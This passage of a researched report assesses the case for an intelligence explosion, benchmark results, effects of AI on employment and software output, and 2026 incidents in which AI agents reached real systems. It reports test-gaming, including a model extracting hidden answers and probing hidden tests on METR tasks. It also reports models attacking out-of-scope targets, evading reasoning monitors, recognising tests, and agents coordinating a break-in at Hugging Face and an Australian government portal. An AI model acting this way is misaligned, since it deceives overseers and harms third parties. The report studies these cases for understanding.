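The series also leaves out how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, even *r* = 1.2 gives people a decade to watch the first 26 units arrive. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could still be frightening.

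### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 15 September, tried to estimate the strength of the feedback. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another, and multiply the links together. If the resulting strength is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the companies add no more staff or computing power. Below 1, the growth rate falls. (Their model is gentler than the series above, because progress below the threshold slows but doesn't have to level off.)

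Two of the three numbers they need come from existing estimates. They assume algorithms have been getting three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which makes the first number, the return on research, about 1. The second is about 6.5, the number of points that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, how much research productivity rises with each additional point, is unknown. For the product of the three to exceed 1, productivity has to rise by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, per point.

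Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of 9%. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points compounds at 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

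The survey probably overstates the benefit, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and doing engineering four times as fast doesn't make research as a whole four times as fast. The true average is therefore probably below 9%. But that average covers more than a year, and they think the benefit per point has been rising, so it may be higher for the newest models.

They also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two computing jobs that each take an hour, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that job becomes instantaneous, training is only twice as fast. AI might also get much better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer, without getting much better at running a grid.

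The paper by Chan and colleagues came out on 28 September with more than twenty signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part. The signatories define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for such an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

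Chan and colleagues' most striking figures assume that AI has already taken over all AI research. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That output would match the work of 20 million researchers, though their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

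Even that many researchers would run out of easy ideas. To allow for this, Chan and colleagues use estimates of the "returns to research effort" in three areas of AI research. Progress accelerates after full automation if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, right at the boundary, for a closely related quantity.

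With the average of the central estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then progress would be about ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extremes, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also note that training a model can take three months or more, and that some research tasks may be hard to automate.

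Computing power might be the most important limit. More researchers help little if they are all waiting for chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how far extra researchers can substitute for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

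The estimates of returns to research effort are shaky too. They come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for the amount of research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they attribute the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence and say that work on the question has relied on flawed data and models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would favour an explosion. Eth and Davidson also signed the September paper, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

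### What theory can establish

The argument establishes that a very capable machine could have aims its makers would hate, and that it could resist correction without any malice or instinct for survival. It also supports a warning that if people build a system much more capable than themselves, give it an open-ended aim that is slightly wrong, and keep no reliable way of stopping it, they should expect serious trouble. Mueller and LeCun give good reasons to question whether people will meet those conditions, but they don't show that a system which met them would be safe.

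Theory can't establish how likely this is. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. With 95% for each it is 77%, and with 50% it is 3%. Two careful people could follow every step and still disagree by a factor of 25. They would need further assumptions to conclude that the result would be extinction. Even a low figure wouldn't mean that AI was safe, because a criminal can misuse a system whose own aims are harmless.

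Theory can't supply dates either. Chan and colleagues mention mid-2028 as a possible time for AI to automate research projects lasting months, but they get that date by extending a measured trend. Davidson and Thomas Houlden have modelled how fast an explosion might go, but they say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence their results.

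The models are more useful for showing what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues want to know what share of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems that do research, because that would help show how strong the feedback is. They found no public data on it.

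## What tests show current systems can and cannot do

In March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50% on a set of puzzle games that members of the public had solved. By September, another model scored 99.9%. Yet in November, the newest models still could not do a research group's everyday work as well as the group expects its employees to. These results bear on the theoretical argument's premises that AGI may come soon and that people may fail to correct a dangerous system in time.

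### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

The puzzle games make up ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, can press a few keys or click on a square, and has to discover the rules and the aim by experimenting. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the scoring rule for each level:

level score = (moves a person needed ÷ moves the model needed)²

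A model that takes 20 moves where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Later levels count more than early ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score among models in March, at 0.50%. If it had completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as a person, it would have scored almost 7%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and that median includes only people who completed the level.

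Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because of what it could remember between moves. OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the testing software kept the model's reasoning and condensed long sessions. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

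OpenAI's complaint seems fair, because people who play the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize prefers the stricter conditions for comparing companies because they give every model the same plain interface, but it now publishes both scores. The choice makes a large difference when a model is set to do little reasoning. At its "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% with its own notes and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved.

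High scores can also come from practice. The foundation believes that models learned the style of its two earlier benchmarks from huge numbers of similar puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in a puzzle although nobody had given it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them unlike the public ones. This makes practice less useful, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar invented games.

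Even so, Astra's result is hard to dismiss. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to win, and it was wrong within six months. It also says it made clear at the launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra, and Epoch reports 97.6%. Astra later solved the one problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

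A mathematician who sets such a problem already knows that it has a definite answer and is worth solving. Much of a research mathematician's skill is in finding questions like that, and the test does not measure that skill.

### When the test is broken

Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The correction cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the old 5% and the new 97.6% are scores on slightly different sets, though removing seven problems cannot explain such a large rise. Published comparisons between companies can also be unreliable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's announcement of Astra first listed a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, at 87.8% on FrontierMath and later at 78%.

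SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, contains 500 real faults in open-source software. A model writes a repair for each fault, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

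A faulty test makes a model look worse than it is, and a leaked answer makes it look better. The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that AI is generally overrated or the claim that it is underrated. But it does show that small differences between high scores on this benchmark mean very little.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR uses a common unit, the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times experts on a range of software and reasoning tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is:

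chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure does not measure how long the model can run.

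METR also uses the same curve to estimate times at 80% success, which are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these estimates from METR's data file in October 2026. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
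| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The gap is large because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that *b* is about 0.6. On that curve, the model would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 40 hours, but its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds.

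That last figure is an extrapolation. METR explained in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99%. The lack of a reliable measurement is a serious problem for anyone thinking of putting AI in charge of an electricity grid, where a 1% failure rate could be far too high.

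Forecasts also depend on which figure in the table forecasters use. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Someone arguing that AGI is near can quote the first increase and a sceptic the second, though the intervals are too wide for either comparison to be precise.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original set, found only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. Most were security puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon without making the model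 much better at anything else.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of METR's test, published on 20 November 2026, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

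If that trend continued, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in around 20 months. This is probably the strongest statistical argument that AGI is near. But METR warned in January that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require working with other people. An engineer, for example, spends part of the year finding out what her colleagues need and changing course when they change their minds, so a model could reach a one-year horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to do her job.

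### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a result, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

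| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

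METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the general trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions as a result.

Sol cheated by improving the recorded result without doing what people wanted, like the imaginary grid system that logs power cuts as maintenance. This is evidence that capable systems sometimes pursue the measure instead of the purpose, as Wiener feared. It is weaker evidence that they seek power, since Sol could cheat at a coding test without gaining control of anything.

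### Work without an answer key

Most of the tests that models do best on have answers a computer can check. Companies can use the same kind of check in training, rewarding a model for each correct answer. The programmer who reviewed METR's method on emptysqua.re therefore thinks what matters most about a month-long task is whether its result can be reliably tested. If it can, he expects models to succeed at the task half the time within five years. But in much real software work, nobody can say for certain what the correct result is.

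METR added some tasks of this sort in November. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference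 submission.

Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents did all the engineering without human help and thought of research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had assembled or made up themselves, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also managed the work badly. Each gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and broke the conference's submission rules.

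Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and fellow researcher Arvind Narayanan had already argued that AI would change the economy slowly, so the result fits their view. But the faults were not subtle, and a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all of them again.

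AI-written papers have done better elsewhere. One company's paper passed review at a conference workshop in 2025, and another company reported an acceptance at a main conference. Kirgis and colleagues object that a company can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Chance also plays a large part in acceptance, since NeurIPS found that about half of its accepted papers would have been rejected if it had repeated the review.

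Opus 4.8 and Sol are no longer the newest models, so these failures might be out of date, but more recent evidence suggests that the general problem remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks cannot represent the whole economy, but they are closer to a job than a puzzle game is.

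Scores on office tasks can overstate a model's ability if they include credit for unfinished work. For example, a model that finds the right flight and enters the passenger's name but never pays has done most of the task without getting the passenger a ticket. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the full completion rate was 20.6% when the test was released in June 2026. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was testing that model the same month, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions of success.

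Consistency matters too. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* relays its results on a test that uses real spreadsheets and financial reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, it would have a 91% chance of answering correctly on any one attempt. An employer who saw only the 91% might not realise that the model would get more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

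In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with figures from inside AI companies, and he thinks the gap between them undermines the most alarming forecasts. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On those tasks the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, is a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's new tasks.

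Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over, but it is a weaker guide to the rate of progress. The 46% success rate was up from 23% in March, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they assign harder work as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

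AI can speed up research without running whole projects. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI as an assistant. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Tests for danger

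A model that fails as a researcher might still help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning novices to work with or without AI and comparing the two groups' laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues (not the Hong who tested models at Epoch) reported a randomised trial of this kind with 153 participants and found that access to AI had no significant effect on their laboratory work.

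This result is only partly reassuring. If AI doubled the share of novices who succeed from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The participants also used models from mid-2025. OpenAI now puts GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" level for biological and chemical capabilities, and no published trial of this kind has used a 2026 model.

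The evidence about computer security is more worrying. A real attack on a network involves many steps, and a model that is good at each one may still fail to complete them all. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for this with a simulated 32-step network attack. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right, and no second tries, would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time. Success on a test like this is therefore much stronger evidence that a model could carry out a real attack than success on separate exercises, though a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

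The Institute has also tested whether models stay within the limits they are given. In September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its authorised scope without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

These percentages count only completed attacks, so they depend on both how often each model tried and how often it succeeded. Sol may have tried nearly as often as Astra and failed more. Either way, the result is direct evidence for part of the theoretical case, because a system took harmful steps that its instructions did not call for. It does not show how often the public version would do this with its filters on, or that the model had any goal beyond finishing its task.

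A model might also behave differently because it realises it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to be very dangerous, thinks such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. OpenAI's findings don't show this, but they make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

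METR had raised the same difficulty in June. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misbehaviour and would probably notice worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This is a practical version of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. METR thinks tests done shortly before a release cannot rule out such concealment, and that checking for it would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

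### Measured against the definitions of AGI

Astra comes closest to AGI under ARC Prize's definition, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC Prize's games, it learned more efficiently than most of the people who succeeded. But the definition covers every skill people can learn, including the philosophical argument in METR's tests and the office work in Epoch's.

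GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is part of Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Astra's game scores show how much it benefits from keeping its reasoning during a session, but not whether a month later it could still use what it had learned.

Under OpenAI's Charter, a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work to count as AGI. Epoch found that six models could not match its ordinary employees. This is evidence against the newest models meeting the Charter's definition, although a system could fail at research and still meet it by doing well enough in accounting, sales, law and other large occupations. Nobody has tested a model across enough of the economy to know whether it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. One clear failure is enough to rule a model out, so Epoch's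 result rules out those six.

The AI Impacts survey asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. By that standard, cost is a problem for Astra even where it outperforms people. Its run scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game.

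## What deployed systems have done at work and in incidents

If AI could soon do most economically valuable work, employers should already see some effects, perhaps higher output, fewer hires or bigger profits. Software companies are a good place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they produce.

### More code, and somewhat more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company would measure output by counting pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, in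 April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of the developers' gain. When He and colleagues allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods may understate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI and the rest as they used it more.

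The company was also an unusually good place for AI to succeed. It set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and spending on the main one rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, so quality probably didn't collapse. However, He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth.

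Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software further towards its users in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
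|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. Developers were launching more apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Neither dataset covers software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit could be hidden.

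Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human work. In a simplified version of their model, which gives the two equal weight and sets both at 1 to begin with, the relationship is:

output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work triples while human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. If AI work becomes infinite, output rises by 26%.

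This is good evidence that the tools in use up to the spring of 2026 were not AGI, since AGI could also do the reviewing and releasing. It is weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because a system that took over the remaining human steps would remove the bottleneck, and output might then rise suddenly after years of modest gains. Both studies' data also predate GPT-6 Astra.

AI shows little sign of transforming company profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August 2026 by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. McKinsey sells advice about AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

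### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records don't show a general loss of jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed the records of several million American workers and found that employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

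Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others, so employment in the exposed group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

AI is a plausible cause of at least part of this gap, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and more and less exposed occupations had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT existed. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

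Other American studies are less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They did find some evidence of a link with remote work. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train, so it could explain some of what people blame on AI.

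OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs of more than 21,000 American firms. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because a growing firm can afford both more software and more staff.

The European evidence is mixed as well. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that in Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen 14% since the third quarter of 2022, although total employment in the most exposed occupations grew. Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026) reports that in France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29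 fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed.

Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell by about 11% for young people and 13% for those aged 30 to 49. Eurofound used a wider age range than the German study, 15 to 29, and classified occupations by how much people in them actually use AI. Either choice could explain the different results.

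Together, these studies make it reasonably likely that AI has left some young people without a first job. That is a real harm, but an assistant that does a junior's routine tasks under an experienced colleague's supervision would be enough to cause it, without AGI.

### What the companies report about their own research

A rapid acceleration would probably show up first inside the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results about 20% of the time when given its code and data. Fifteen months later, they scored near the maximum on that test. Anthropic also says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now the constraint, much as it was at the company He and colleagues studied.

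In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic has reported that it sees no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people may have given it the easiest quarter of the work.

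OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study. OpenAI's agents had an overall success rate of 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. More than half of the successful tasks of that length needed a human to intervene, so if both figures describe the same set of tasks, the agents completed fewer than 18% without help.

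All of these figures come from the companies, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its index. The 26% and the "intern" suit the companies' interests and deserve some scepticism. The admissions about pace and human help are easier to believe because they don't serve those interests, and they also fit what Kirgis and colleagues found.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still matters, even if the index is too high. But the index measures AI's spread through one company's research, not the strength of the feedback that an intelligence explosion would need.

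### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they got past its controls. They compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

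Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to press accounts of their findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

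The known harm was small for an operation of that size. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents reached five customer datasets but did not affect its other models, applications or software packages, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report drawing on NBC News.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face said they were after the answers to a security test. Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, says they were trying to hide that they had cheated. All three accounts link the motive to the test, and none mentions anything else the agents wanted from Hugging Face.

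A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicines. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent was refused certain data it asked for. It then got into an old portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health system, and copied unpublished figures and internal files. The figures were totals, and the government believes that the agent saw no personal data.

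OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for about eight weeks. It found it on 11 August and took another 30 days to tell the government, by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show further delays, and some worry, in Canberra. By September the government knew that agents had entered at least four of its sites.

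The Australian government called the intrusion unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the intrusion should not have happened. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it report an intrusion into a New South Wales crime-research database within 48 hours. The prime minister has since accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents, and a parliamentary committee wants independent safety audits, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

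In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. An Anthropic executive told the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

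Financiarul reports more than 100 incidents across the leading AI companies. The number is hard to interpret because an incident might be a real attack or an agent opening one web page it should not have.

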